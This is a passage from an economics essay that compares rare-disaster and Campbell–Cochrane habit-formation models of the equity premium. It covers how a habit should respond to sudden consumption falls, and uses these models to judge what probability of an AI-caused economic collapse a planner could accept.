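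These calculations still treated each disaster as an instant, permanent loss. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2013) allowed disasters to unfold over several years and consumption to grow unusually fast afterwards. They found that consumption fell by about 30 per cent on average, took six years to reach its lowest point, and later regained about half the loss. A temporary loss frightens investors less than a permanent one, so the γ needed to match the premium rose to 6.4. Barro, who worked on both studies, and Jin say that this may be unrealistically high.

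Barro and Jin's model, estimated with consumption data for 42 economies from 1851 to 2012, separates the immediate effect of each disaster year from the permanent loss. In the first year of a disaster, consumption drops by about 8 per cent on average. Each disaster year also lowers the long-run path of consumption by about 3 per cent. The temporary part of the loss fades quickly, with 30 per cent of it left after a year. On average, 56 per cent of the total fall is permanent, but this share varies widely. In 42 per cent of simulated disasters, consumption eventually ends up higher than it would have been without the disaster, perhaps because some wars and depressions remove bad institutions. In many of the others, the permanent loss must be much larger than average.

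Huang, Jin and Zhou, in *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters*, estimated a related model on data going back to 1833.

| Work | Falls counted | Average depth | Average length | Share of fall regained | γ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barro | GDP, 15% or more | 29% | Treated as instant | None assumed | About 4 |
| Barro and Ursúa | Consumption, 10% or more | 22% | 3.6 years | None assumed | 3.5 |
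| Nakamura and colleagues | Estimated disasters | 30% | 6 years to the lowest point | 48% | 6.4 |
| Barro and Jin | Estimated disasters of 10% or more | 28% | 5.0 years | 44% (any depth) | About 6 |
| Huang and colleagues | Estimated disasters of 10% or more | 22% | 2.0 years (any depth) | 55.5% (any depth) | 5.2 |

The lengths differ partly because the studies define the start and end of a disaster differently. The three estimates of recovery are closer, at roughly half.

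In the running example, the whole fall is permanent. If consumption instead regained 44 per cent of a one-third fall at the pace Barro and Jin estimate, a planner with γ = 2 and β = 0.89 would count the collapse as about 40 per cent less harmful. The example is therefore pessimistic compared with the average disaster, though many real disasters have left permanent losses at least as large in proportion.

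An immediate fall of one third is unusual but has precedents. Huang and colleagues estimate that, at its worst, the Second World War reduced consumption by about a third in a single year in both Japan and Russia.

### The objection that disasters are slow

Constantinides (2008) objected that Barro's method puts falls that build up over several years into the model as if they happened at once. This matters a great deal under power utility, where the premium depends only on sudden falls. In Tsai and Wachter's Great Depression example, replacing a 1 per cent chance of a 25 per cent fall with a 4 per cent chance of a 7 per cent fall, because the Depression took four years, lowers the premium from 4.8 to 0.31 per cent.

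Julliard and Ghosh (2012), in *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, argued that if Barro's disaster model were true, a history like America's, with such high share returns and steady consumption, would itself be a rare event. The model could then explain the puzzle only by assuming that Americans had been extraordinarily lucky.

Most replies replace power utility with Epstein and Zin's preferences. Economists call these recursive because they define the value of a person's prospects today, V(t), in terms of its value next year:

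V(t) = [(1 − β)C(t)^(1−1/ψ) + βM(t)^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

M(t) = (E[V(t+1)^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).

M is the certain value the person would accept in place of next year's uncertain one, and γ determines how far M lies below the average. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, measures how willing she is to shift consumption between dates. At ψ = 1 and γ = 1 the formulas take a logarithmic form. Power utility is the special case in which γ = 1/ψ. If γ is greater than 1/ψ, bad news about the future raises her marginal utility today, even before her consumption changes.

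This means a slow disaster can frighten investors as soon as it begins. In Tsai and Wachter's version, consumption never jumps, and a disaster starts as a drop in expected consumption growth. With γ = 4 and power utility, disasters add nothing to the premium on a claim to consumption. With ψ = 2, the premium is 2.7 per cent, and it rises to 6.9 per cent for shares whose dividends move three times as much as consumption.

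*The Dynamics of Crises and the Equity Premium* (Branger, Kraft and Meinerding, 2014) uses falls of only 3 to 7 per cent, which match the pattern of bad years in 42 countries. Some of these falls also start a crisis in which further falls are more likely. With 5 per cent falls, the premium in good times is 6.9 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent if falls of the same size and average frequency arrive independently. The paper also matches the average return on shares in simulations that include the bad years, which answers the complaint about luck. But the extra premium is much smaller when ψ is low, and regressions of consumption growth on interest rates usually point to a low ψ. Tsai and Wachter reply that, in their kind of model, such regressions would find a low ψ whatever its true value. The disaster explanation can therefore meet the objection about speed, but it then depends on ψ, which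 economists find hard to measure.

The dispute matters less for the AI decision than for share prices. If a one-third fall happened in four yearly steps instead of all at once, its contribution to the premium under power utility with γ = 2 would drop by about four-fifths. A planner who adds up utility along the path with β = 0.89 would count it as only about a fifth less harmful, because people end up just as poor. Judging the harm of slow disasters by the premium alone would therefore badly underestimate it.

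*Rare States and Long-Run Pricing* (Lu and Stachurski, 2026) shows that lasting disasters also affect the value of distant payments. A fixed payment is especially valuable if it arrives when people are poor, and a later payment date leaves more time for a disaster to begin first. In the paper's illustrative calibration with power utility, the price component associated with disasters makes up roughly 95 per cent of today's price of a payment due in 25 years, even when the economy starts in normal times. Disasters that are unlikely in any one year can therefore account for most of a long-term valuation.

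### When the risk changes instead of the preferences

A constant chance of disaster can explain why shares earn a premium, but not why their prices swing so much in years without a disaster. Wachter (2013), in *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?*, let the chance vary over time. In the version that Tsai and Wachter present, the chance averages 2.2 per cent a year and risk aversion, γ, stays at 3. Random shocks push the chance above or below its average, and the gap takes about six years to halve.

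A rise in the chance of disaster has opposing effects on share prices. Investors expect lower dividends and demand a higher premium, which lowers prices. They also want to save more, which lowers the safe interest rate and so raises prices. Under power utility, with Tsai and Wachter's parameters, these effects cancel exactly. If ψ is 1 or more, the interest rate moves less and share prices fall. This fall is consistent with Berkman, Jacobsen and Lee (2011), cited by Tsai and Wachter, who find that share prices around the world drop when political crises become more likely.

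The next table gives the typical result in simulated 65-year periods without a disaster, alongside American data for 1948–2013.

| Statistic, % a year except the ratio | Data | Constant chance, ψ = 1 | Varying chance, power utility | Varying chance, ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on Treasury bills | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Equity premium | 7.7 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Standard deviation of share returns | 17.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
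| Sharpe ratio | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Only the combination of a varying chance of disaster and recursive preferences comes close to the data in every row. Even so, it produces only about half the observed variation in the price/dividend ratio in periods without disasters.

Campbell and Cochrane's model produces similar results from the opposite assumptions, a constant risk and changing risk aversion. Its premium rises only after consumption has done badly, whereas the premium in Wachter's model can rise while consumption grows normally, if people come to think a disaster is more likely. Nobody can observe the surplus ratio or the chance of a disaster directly, and economists used share prices in both models to help decide how slowly the hidden variable moves. A good fit to share prices is therefore weak evidence for one model over the other.

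The two accounts differ on what determines the largest chance of collapse that a planner considering AI would accept. If her preferences are fixed, a slump may change her estimate of the danger but not that limit. With a habit, the limit also depends on how far consumption is above the habit when she decides.

### Estimating the chance of disaster without share prices

Wachter's disaster probabilities came from share prices, so using them to explain share prices is circular. Huang and colleagues add that such estimates reflect investors' beliefs, which may be wrong, and that they may include risks unrelated to disasters.

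Huang and colleagues instead estimate the chance of a disaster from consumption data for 42 economies between 1833 and 2014. They fill gaps with GDP and use no financial data. Each country's yearly chance normally drifts back towards about 1.8 per cent, but it can jump because of an unexpected event, a world disaster or a disaster already under way in the country. They choose the probabilities and jumps that best account for the recorded falls in consumption.

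The consumption-based estimates for the United States differ greatly from those based on financial markets. Wachter's series, based on share prices, peaks at 14 per cent in 1920 and 12.5 per cent in 1932, while Huang and colleagues, using consumption, put the chance above 60 per cent in both years. For 1982 the share-price estimate is higher, at 10.8 per cent compared with 2 per cent. Barro and Liao (2021) used the prices of options that pay out if the stock market crashes, and their estimate reached 42.5 per cent in 2008. The consumption-based estimate peaked at 4 per cent the following year.

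Huang and colleagues consider their figures more accurate because they fit the known history better, but that fit partly reflects hindsight. An estimate for 1932 that uses the whole record already includes the fall in 1932, so nobody could have made it in 1931. They also test their index on later data, and it helps to predict share returns over long periods. This is useful evidence that the index measures something investors care about, but it does not show that the probabilities are right.

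### What carries over to an AI collapse

History is most useful for choosing the depth of the collapse. A 10 per cent fall is about the smallest that economists count as a disaster, and a fall of one third is slightly deeper than the average in Barro's list. Many countries have had falls of both sizes. But a fall of one third in the whole world's consumption probably has no precedent in the record, since about half of Barro's countries had no fall as large as 15 per cent even during the world wars and the Depression.

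This also limits what one can infer about recovery. Countries that regained half their losses usually did so while other economies could still trade with them or lend to them. A collapse that hit every country at once might last longer. The data are weakest for the worst cases. Barro had no figures for Indonesia between 1942 and 1948 or for Greece during most of the First World War, and Tsai and Wachter note that their data leave out Russia and the American South after the Civil War.

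The historical probability of 1.7 per cent a year, or about 16 per cent over ten years, does not apply to an AI collapse. It measures the risk of wars and depressions, which society faces whether or not it accepts the AI. An AI collapse would have a new cause, and its probability would depend on how the systems work and how people use them. Barro's list has no information on either. Neither does Huang and colleagues' index, because it rises only after consumption has changed.

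Calculating p* does not require knowing the actual chance of an AI collapse. Evidence on that chance has to come from research on AI risk.

Speed is harder to settle because the historical data are annual, so they don't show whether a fall took a day or eleven months. The difference hardly matters under power utility, but it may matter a great deal with a habit. Consumption falls by 8 per cent in the first year of a typical disaster, and normally only 5.7 per cent of consumption lies above the habit.

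## Deciding how the habit reacts to a sudden fall

Campbell and Cochrane designed their habit rule for small surprises. In a typical month of their calibration, consumption differs from what people expected by about 0.43 per cent. Measured in logarithms, a sudden fall of 10 per cent is 24 times as large, and a fall of one third is 94 times as large. The rule multiplies the surprise by the sensitivity λ to get the change in log surplus, s, but λ rises as the surplus shrinks. So the effect of a large fall depends on whether λ keeps its old value throughout the fall or rises during it.

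In an ordinary recession, like the 2 per cent shortfall worked out above, the difference is harmless. The difficulty appears once one writes the model in continuous time:

ds = (1 − φ)(s̄ − s)dt + λ(s)(dc − g dt).

When consumption jumps instead of moving smoothly, s has one value just before the jump and another just after. As Campbell and Cochrane point out in their 2015 reply to critics, the equation doesn't specify whether the s in λ(s) is the earlier value, the later one or something in between. We can't settle this with consumption data, because figures collected at intervals look the same whether consumption jumped or moved smoothly but very fast. We can't settle it with share prices either, because the model accounts for them equally well in both cases.

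### Two rules for a jump

The left-limit rule applies the old sensitivity to the whole fall:

Δs = λ(s before) × Δc.

Suppose consumption falls by 10 per cent from the steady state. Then Δc is ln 0.9, or −0.105, and λ is 16.5, so s falls by 1.74 and S drops from 0.057 to 0.010.

With γ = 2, utility is −1/(C − X), or −1/(CS), so 1/(CS) is the disutility of living at that level for a given time. Since λ equals 1/S̄ − 1 at the steady state, a sudden fall by a fraction b multiplies disutility by (1 − b)^(−1/S̄), or roughly (1 − b)^(−17.5). Under the left-limit rule, people in normal times therefore view a sudden fall as though they had power utility with a γ of 18.5, which gives the same multiple.

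The continuous-limit rule treats a jump as an extremely fast slide and updates λ at every point on the way down. Dividing each small change in s by the current λ and adding up gives

∫ ds/λ(s) = Δc,

where the integral runs from s before the fall to s after it. With the λ of 1999 one can solve this almost completely. The definition of λ implies S̄(1 + λ) = √(1 − 2(s − s̄)). Squaring both sides and differentiating gives ds = −S̄²(1 + λ)dλ. Dividing by λ and integrating then gives

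S̄² × {[ln λ + λ] after − [ln λ + λ] before} = −Δc.

For the 10 per cent fall, ln λ + λ starts at 19.35. Dividing 0.105 by S̄² = 0.00325 gives 32.43, so ln λ + λ must rise to 51.78. This happens at λ = 47.9, which by the definition of λ means that S is 0.0019, a fifth of its value under the left-limit rule.

This formula differs from the one printed in the reply, where Campbell and Cochrane multiply ln λ by S̄ instead of S̄² and omit the minus sign. Apart from the sign, their version is correct for a slightly different function, (1/S̄)(√(1 − 2(s − s̄)) − 1), with the −1 inside the bracket. That function is zero at the steady state, so a small fall in consumption there would leave the surplus unchanged. Elsewhere in the reply they define λ as they did in 1999, and their argument doesn't depend on the closed form. But using the printed formula to value a collapse would give the wrong answer.

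Both rules are standard in the mathematics of random processes. The left-limit rule goes back to Kiyosi Itô and the continuous-limit rule to Steven Marcus. *Strong uniform Wong–Zakai approximations of Lévy-driven Marcus SDEs* (Pavlyukevich and Thipyarat, 2025) describes a jump in a Marcus equation as an idealisation of infinitely fast motion along a curve. It replaces the jumps with steep straight lines and proves that the solutions approach the Marcus solution as the lines get steeper. Campbell and Cochrane cite an earlier treatment, *Stratonovich stochastic differential equations driven by general semimartingales* (Kurtz, Pardoux and Protter, 1995).

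The table applies both rules to three sudden falls from the steady state. The last column measures disutility immediately after the fall. Under power utility with γ = 2, its values would be 1.05, 1.11 and 1.5.

| Sudden fall | Rule | Surplus ratio S | Local curvature | Disutility, normal = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.057 | 35 | 1 |
| 5% | Left limit | 0.024 | 82 | 2.5 |
| 5% | Continuous limit | 0.017 | 121 | 3.6 |
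| 10% | Left limit | 0.010 | 201 | 6.4 |
| 10% | Continuous limit | 0.0019 | 1,040 | 33 |
| One third | Left limit | 0.00007 | 28,700 | 1,230 |
| One third | Continuous limit | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹³ |

The amount by which consumption exceeds habit differs between the two rules by less than half after a 5 per cent fall in consumption, by a factor of five after a 10 per cent fall and by a factor of more than 50 billion after a fall of one third. Someone who normally spends $100,000 a year spends $5,700 more than her habit. If her spending falls by one third to $66,667, it exceeds her habit by $4.64 under the left-limit rule and by less than a billionth of a dollar under the continuous-limit rule.

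Both rules keep consumption above habit by making the habit drop at once, by almost 30 per cent when consumption falls by a third, so neither treats habits as too slow to react. They differ only in how thin a margin they leave between consumption and the new habit, and with γ = 2 that margin alone determines utility.

The extreme figures are also sensitive to the calibration. Using annual instead of monthly parameters raises S̄ from 0.057 to 0.059. This change alone cuts the largest figure in the table by a factor of seven, but it cuts the corresponding left-limit figure by only about a fifth.

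Updating λ makes a fall worse in the habit model because the closer people are to their habit, the larger the percentage of their surplus that a further loss destroys. In other models, updating softens the fall. *Marcus versus Stratonovich for Systems with Jump Noise* (Chechkin and Pavlyukevich, 2014) gives an example in which a quantity responds to shocks in proportion to its own size. A shock of −0.5 halves the quantity under the left-limit rule but reduces it by only 39 per cent under the continuous-limit rule, because each part of the fall leaves less to lose.

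### The same falls spread over five years

Most historical disasters took years, and a gradual fall gives the habit some time to adapt. Suppose consumption slips below its normal path by the same percentage each month for five years, until it is 10 per cent or one third below. The next table compares disutility at the end of the five years with what it would have been on the normal path. The left-limit rule holds λ fixed within each month, as in the published model.

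| Fall | Left limit, at once | Continuous limit, at once | Left limit, over 5 years | Continuous limit, over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 33 | 12 | 12 |
| One third | 1,230 | 7 × 10¹³ | 3.5 billion | 5 billion |

The two rules differ much only when the fall is sudden, because a gradual fall consists of small steps and λ barely changes within each one.

Under the continuous-limit rule, spreading the fall over five years makes its lowest point less painful, as one would expect. Under the left-limit rule, it makes the lowest point of the one-third fall nearly three million times more painful, because λ can rise at each of the sixty steps, and this outweighs the habit's five years of adaptation. Even without any delay, splitting the fall into two equal jumps raises disutility from 1,230 to about 680,000 times normal. A planner using the left-limit rule must therefore know how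 many jumps a collapse came in, even if they were seconds apart, and it's hard to think of a reason why people should care about that.

The gradual one-third fall also casts doubt on the model itself. Consumption in this example shrinks by about 6 per cent a year. Several countries have lived through something similar, and it is not believable that their people's disutility rose five-billionfold. This figure comes from the shape of λ at very low values of S, not from the choice of jump rule, since both rules produce billions. Campbell and Cochrane chose that shape to keep the interest rate constant.

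### A month of fasting

The left-limit rule has another strange consequence, which economists discovered before anyone wrote about jumps in this model. In *Optimal Endowment Destruction under Campbell-Cochrane Habit Formation*, Ljungqvist and Uhlig (2009) asked what a benevolent government would do if it could destroy part of the economy's output. They simulated 100 histories of 200 years each, using the monthly model with its published parameters, and compared average welfare with and without regular destruction.

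In the model, people are better off if the government destroys 10 per cent of output in one month of every year. Without the policy, they would need nearly 16 per cent more consumption for ever to do as well. Destroying 5 per cent is worth 9 per cent of consumption. Destroying 20 per cent does harm on average, equivalent to losing 8 per cent of consumption, because some histories begin with a low surplus, when a large cut is catastrophic. If the economy starts at the steady state, destroying 20 per cent still brings a gain of 6 per cent.

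The benefit arises because the habit falls again when output returns. Suppose consumption is 100 and the habit 94.3, ignoring normal growth. When the government destroys 10 per cent of output, consumption drops to 90 and the habit to 89.1. The surplus is now less than 1, and people's disutility that month is 6.4 times normal. But the sensitivity, λ, has risen from 16.5 to 36. When consumption returns to 100 the next month, the rule applies this higher sensitivity to the whole rise, and the surplus ratio increases 45-fold, to 0.46. The habit therefore falls to 54, even though consumption has risen. People now have eight times their usual surplus, and it fades by only 13 per cent a year in logarithms. With the published parameters, they make up for the bad month within seven months, and everything after that is a gain.

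In 1999 Campbell and Cochrane wrote that habit "moves nonnegatively with consumption everywhere" and that more consumption is always socially desirable. Ljungqvist and Uhlig show that both claims hold only for tiny changes. If the habit stays fixed, a 1 per cent rise in consumption increases S by 1/S − 1 per cent, a figure that shrinks as S grows. Because λ is held at its old value, S keeps growing at the initial, faster rate, which is possible only if the habit falls. This also happens without deliberate destruction. In their simulations without any government policy, consumption grows faster than average in half of all months, and in roughly a quarter of those months the habit ends up lower than it would have been with average growth.

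By their calculation, a one-off destruction of output at the steady state lowers welfare if it is smaller than 0.07 per cent of the month's output, but moderately larger ones raise it. When they swapped in a conventional habit that is linear in past consumption, such a destruction always lowered welfare. The paradox therefore comes from this particular habit rule, not from habits in general.

Some of the gains also depend on a negative habit, which makes no economic sense. The surplus ratio can exceed 1 only if the habit is negative, and Ljungqvist and Uhlig put no upper limit on the ratio. In the best policy they found, the government destroys output for at most about three months, pushes the surplus ratio to around nine million, and then leaves the economy alone for some 25 years. Even a single destruction of more than about 12 per cent at the steady state makes the habit negative. But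 the habit does not become negative in the 10 per cent example, so banning negative habits would not remove the paradox.

### The reply: let the surplus adjust during the fall

Ljungqvist and Uhlig acknowledged in 2009 that their results might disappear in continuous time. A version of their critique appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2015, and Campbell and Cochrane's reply in the same issue develops the point about continuous time.

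They repeated the experiment in daily steps. Consumption fell a little each day for 30 days, to the same low as in the monthly version, then recovered in the same way over the next 30. With λ recalculated every day, destroying output was always harmful and extra output was always beneficial. Even shorter steps gave practically the same result. This happens because, in a continuous recovery, λ has the same value at each level of consumption as it had during the decline, so the surplus ends where it began if the whole episode is fast enough.

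Campbell and Cochrane's figure for this comparison covers cuts of at most 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of the smaller collapse considered here. But the retracing argument applies to a fall of any size and removes the benefits of destruction completely. A critic can't restore them by shortening the episode. Campbell and Cochrane imagine the critic replying that the government could destroy output for a single day, and they would answer that the surplus should then adjust every hour.

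They call the left-limit rule pathological because it implies that a government could make everyone better off by cutting off the electricity for a millisecond. They conclude that anyone who adds jumps to the model should use the continuous-limit rule, though they don't claim that it is right for every model. For example, an investor who has borrowed to buy shares can avoid bankruptcy by selling as prices fall continuously, but she may be ruined if prices jump faster than she can trade. A model of that danger should use the left-limit rule. They see no obvious reason why consumption should be able to move faster than the surplus ratio in the same way, particularly since the habit already moves immediately.

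The comparison with an investor fits a lasting collapse badly. The investor does better under the continuous-limit rule than under the left-limit rule because she can adjust. In the habit model, the continuous-limit rule gives the worse outcome. It removes the benefit that the left-limit rule creates if consumption recovers, and it makes the loss much larger if people stay poor. Campbell and Cochrane were arguing about output that disappears and returns, and their reply does not test the rule against a large, lasting fall.

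In an earlier draft, Campbell and Cochrane asked the question that matters most for a collapse: "Do habits adjust while the house is burning down?" They saw no need to argue about it, because they had a version of the model without the paradox. That was reasonable in a dispute over whether the model has absurd implications, but a planner who fears a sudden collapse needs an answer.

### Why a quick recovery can change the answer

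The running example assumes that consumption never returns to its old path, but an AI collapse could be much shorter. If a failure shut down payment systems or power grids, consumption might drop by 10 per cent for a month and then recover completely. The next table compares total disutility over the whole future with the total on the normal growth path. Both totals are discounted at β = 0.89 and ignore ordinary fluctuations.

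| Sudden 10% fall from the steady state | Left limit | Continuous limit | Power utility, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends suddenly after one month | 0.49 | 1.35 | 1.001 |
| Never made up | 3.0 | 9.3 | 1.11 |

Under the left-limit rule, the month-long collapse halves people's expected disutility over the rest of time. This is the fasting result again, with an AI failure in place of the government. Refusing the AI is then worse than either outcome of accepting it, so the planner should accept even if she is certain that the collapse will happen. The formula for the break-even probability p* gives a number outside the range from 0 to 1. If people also became used to fast growth, so that success left S at 0.057, failure would be better than success, leaving total disutility at 49 per cent of normal rather than 63 per cent.

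Under the continuous-limit rule, the same month raises total disutility by about a third, so the planner would refuse faster AI growth if the collapse were likely enough. The economy is the same in both cases. Whether the collapse counts as a harm or a benefit depends on how the habit is assumed to react to a sudden fall, a choice that Campbell and Cochrane did not have to make in 1999.

This reversal can also happen when the collapse lasts longer than a month. Under the left-limit rule, a sudden 10 per cent fall leaves people better off if consumption returns suddenly to its old path within about nine months. A gradual recovery reduces the effect without removing it. If consumption drops by 10 per cent at once and then climbs back in many small steps, S ends at about 0.088, 50 per cent higher than before the fall, unless the recovery is slow enough for the extra surplus to fade before it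 ends. S ends higher because the left-limit rule understates the damage from the sudden fall compared with the small steps of the recovery, so people gain more on the way up than they lost on the way down.

The paradox disappears when the fall is deep enough. Utility cannot rise above zero, so a later boost to the surplus can at most cancel all future disutility, which on the normal path equals about seven and a half years at today's level. A sudden fall of one third raises disutility to 1,230 times its normal level, and a month of that equals more than 100 years at today's level. Such a fall is therefore a disaster under both rules even if it lasts only a month. Under the left-limit rule, a one-month fall from the steady state changes from a benefit to a harm at a depth of about 22 per cent.

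### Choosing between the rules for a collapse

There are two arguments for the left-limit rule. The first is that the published model works this way from one month to the next, and Chechkin and Pavlyukevich say that the rule tends to suit equations derived from a model in discrete steps, as in mathematical finance. Campbell and Cochrane considered this defence in their draft and called it lawyerly, because such a small change in the calculation removes the problem. The second argument comes from physical systems. Chechkin and Pavlyukevich report that in some of them either rule can emerge, depending on whether the shock dies away faster than the system adjusts. By analogy, the left-limit rule would be right if an AI collapse happened faster than people's sensitivity to further losses could change.

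One can hold sensitivity, λ, fixed during a sudden fall, but it is not clear what this would mean. Sensitivity in this model reflects how little people have left above their habit, so it changes as soon as their consumption does. If people's attitudes can't change during the fall, the natural conclusion is that their habit can't either. Yet the left-limit rule lets the habit drop by nearly 30 per cent in an instant while holding λ fixed.

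The continuous-limit rule is more coherent than the left-limit rule, because it gives the same answer however many steps a fall comes in and never turns a loss of output into a gain. But it relies entirely on the shape of λ at surplus ratios that no economy in the data has come near. For a fall of one third, we can conclude from its result only that the loss would be unbearable. The left-limit rule needs only the value of λ at the steady state, where the calibration has at least some connection to evidence. This makes its figures less extreme, but no better founded.

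For a collapse that lasts, as in the running example, it makes sense to calculate p* under both rules, because the left-limit result shows how much the habit matters even on the milder reading. The choice of rule matters for a lasting 10 per cent fall, which multiplies total disutility by 3 under one rule and by 9 under the other. With a fall of one third, both figures are so much larger than any gain from faster growth that the choice makes almost no practical difference. For a collapse that might reverse within a year, only the continuous-limit rule is usable, since under the left-limit rule the chance that the AI fails can count in its favour.

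## Calibrating habit and disasters together

Campbell and Cochrane's habit model and Barro's disaster model each explain the whole equity premium on their own. Someone with Campbell and Cochrane's preferences who also faced Barro's disasters would therefore demand a far higher return on shares than anyone has observed. A planner who combines the models without recalibrating either counts the same evidence twice.

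Even the smallest fall in consumption that economists call a disaster can add the whole premium again to what the habit already explains. Under the left-limit rule, marginal utility responds to a sudden fall from the steady state as it would under power utility with a γ of 35. If consumption has a 1.7 per cent chance each year of falling by 10 per cent, the premium formula for disasters then gives 6.7 percentage points, compared with 0.04 at γ = 2. This assumes that share prices fall no further than consumption.

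Seo and Wachter (2016), in *Option prices in a model with stochastic disaster risk*, make a related complaint about work that adds rare events to habit models. The original models were already designed to match the equity premium and share volatility, so the rare events are an extra mechanism.

### The price of a safe bond

The safe interest rate is an even stricter test. Today's price of a bond that pays one unit of consumption next year whatever happens is the expected value of β times next year's marginal utility, divided by marginal utility now. In the 1999 calibration the price is 0.991, which corresponds to the safe rate of 0.94 per cent.

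A possible disaster makes this bond more valuable, because it still pays when people are desperate. If q is the yearly chance of a sudden fall by a fraction b, the price under the left-limit rule becomes

0.991 × [1 + q × ((1 − b)^(−γ/S̄) − 1)].

Seo and Wachter's interest-rate formula for power utility contains the same disaster term, with an exponent of γ instead of γ/S̄. At γ = 2, the exponent is 2 rather than the 35 it is with the habit, and a 1.7 per cent chance of losing a third of consumption raises the price of the bond by only 2 per cent.

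| Sudden fall, 1.7% chance a year | Marginal utility after the fall, normal = 1 | Price of the bond | β that would restore a safe rate of 0.94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.991 | 0.896 |
| 3.9% | 4.0 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 40 | 1.65 | 0.54 |
| One third | 1.5 million | 25,400 | 0.000035 |

With a one-third fall in consumption, people in the model would give up more than 25,000 units of consumption today for one certain unit next year. Real people would store food instead. Allowing for the risk of default on Treasury bills lowers the price only slightly. If the government defaulted in 40 per cent of disasters and bondholders then lost a third of their money, the price would still be about 22,000 units.

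A fall raises the price by 0.991 × 0.017 × (M − 1), where M is marginal utility after the fall. Keeping that rise to 0.05 or less limits M to 3.97 and the fall to 3.9 per cent. Even a fall of that size would put the safe rate at about −4 per cent a year. The 1999 calibration therefore can't accommodate any event that economists would count as a disaster. The problem is worse under the continuous-limit rule, where a 10 per cent fall would push the price to about 19.

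### What the discount factor can repair

Since β multiplies the price of the bond, a lower β can always bring the average safe rate back to 0.94 per cent. A 3.9 per cent fall requires only a modest reduction in β, from 0.896 to 0.85, but a one-third fall would require people to care almost 29,000 times less about next year than about this one.

A lower β barely changes the excessive premium that people demand for bearing disaster risk, because it reduces the price of every payment due next year, safe or risky, by the same proportion.

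It can't keep the interest rate steady either. The sensitivity function λ holds the rate constant only if all shocks are ordinary. Fear of a disaster also grows as the surplus shrinks, and nothing offsets it. If β is 0.85 and the possible disaster is a 3.9 per cent fall, the safe rate is 0.94 per cent at the steady state, but nearly 6 per cent at the top of a boom and about −2 per cent after the ordinary recession described earlier.

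A planner would also have to use the new β to value faster growth. At β = 0.54, the value needed for falls of 10 per cent, utility ten years ahead would have only 0.2 per cent of the weight of utility now, so she would ignore nearly all the benefits of AI. A β chosen to correct the bond price, rather than anything about AI, would then determine her decision.

### A habit that reacts less to large falls

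Published models that combine habits with disasters avoid these absurd prices by changing the habit. The best known is in Du (2011), *General equilibrium pricing of options with habit formation and event risks*. Du's habit is an extension of one that Menzly, Santos and Veronesi proposed in 2004, in which the inverse of the surplus ratio, G = 1/S, takes the place of its logarithm. With log utility, G is also the local curvature, and marginal utility is G/C. The rule is

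dG = k(Ḡ − G)dt − a(G − G_min)(dc − E[dc]).

The first term pulls G back towards its long-run average, Ḡ, at speed k. The second term raises G when consumption grows less than expected, and a sets the strength of this effect. G can't fall below G_min, so the surplus can't rise above 1/G_min. G has no upper limit but is always finite, so consumption stays above the habit. Because E[dc] includes the chance of a disaster, adding disasters does not change the long-run average of G.

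*How Bad Will the Potential Economic Disasters Be?* (2008), apparently an earlier version of Du's article, lets γ differ from 1 by using G = S^(−γ), but its estimate of γ is not significantly different from 1.

*Rare Disasters, Credit, and Option Market Puzzles* (Christoffersen, Du and Elkamhi, 2017) applies the log-utility version to corporate bonds as well as to shares and options. The 2013 working paper, *Rare Disasters and Credit Market Puzzles*, sets out the calibration.

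| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a disaster | 2% |
| Fall in consumption | 15%, sudden and permanent |
| Average of G, Ḡ | 33.97 |
| Minimum of G, G_min | 20, so S is at most 0.05 |
| Speed of return, k | 0.16 a year |
| Strength of response, a | 39.4 |
| Impatience | 4% a year |

Christoffersen and colleagues chose a disaster size of 15 per cent because the average disaster measured by Nakamura and colleagues was about 30 per cent deep and roughly half of it was later reversed. They took Ḡ and k from Menzly, Santos and Veronesi, whose model had no disasters. They then weakened the habit's response by cutting a from 79.39 to 39.4, so that the equity premium would be 5.9 per cent with disasters included. Disasters account for about 39 per cent of that premium, and ordinary fluctuations for the rest. The average safe rate is 1.4 per cent.

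In this model, a 15 per cent fall in consumption raises marginal utility about fourfold when G is near its average, and never more than 8.7-fold. In the 1999 calibration under the left-limit rule, the same fall would raise it about 300-fold. Yet the two models have almost the same average local curvature, at 34 and 35, and almost the same sensitivity of log surplus to small shocks, at about 16.

The difference comes mostly from log utility. With γ = 1 instead of 2, marginal utility is proportional to 1/(C − X) rather than 1/(C − X)², which reduces the factor of 300 to about 17. The rest comes from writing the rule in terms of G. In a large fall, each unit of log consumption lost then adds a fixed amount to G, whereas in Campbell and Cochrane's version it multiplies 1/S by a fixed factor. For a one-third fall, the new rule gives a factor of about 11, compared with 1.5 million.

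This protection depends on the left-limit rule, which applies the value of G just before a disaster to the whole fall. If G could adjust during the fall, as Campbell and Cochrane recommend, G − G_min would grow exponentially, and a 15 per cent fall would raise marginal utility almost 300-fold. The published fit therefore shows only that one can safely combine a curvature of 34 with sudden disasters under a particular treatment of jumps, and that treatment gives different answers depending on whether one writes the habit rule in terms of G or log S.

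### What options and corporate bonds add

Habit and disasters can each produce the same equity premium, so the premium alone can't show how much of the fear in share prices comes from each. Du used option prices to try to separate the two. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, which insures against a fall in the market. Traders usually express its price as an implied volatility, the volatility of share returns that would justify the price in the standard Black–Scholes formula. Options that pay out only after a large fall have a higher implied volatility than those that pay out after any fall, and the gap indicates how much investors will pay for protection against a crash.

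*How Bad Will the Potential Economic Disasters Be?* finds a gap of 10.4 percentage points between one-month S&P 500 options that pay out after a fall of more than 8 per cent and those that pay out after any fall. Disasters of the kind Barro assumed, without a habit, produce a gap of more than 18 points. Without disasters, the habit model of Menzly, Santos and Veronesi produces a gap of only 3.1 points, and Campbell and Cochrane's produces one with the wrong sign. Habit raises the equity premium without adding much to the price of crash insurance, so the size of the gap helps to identify the size of the disaster.

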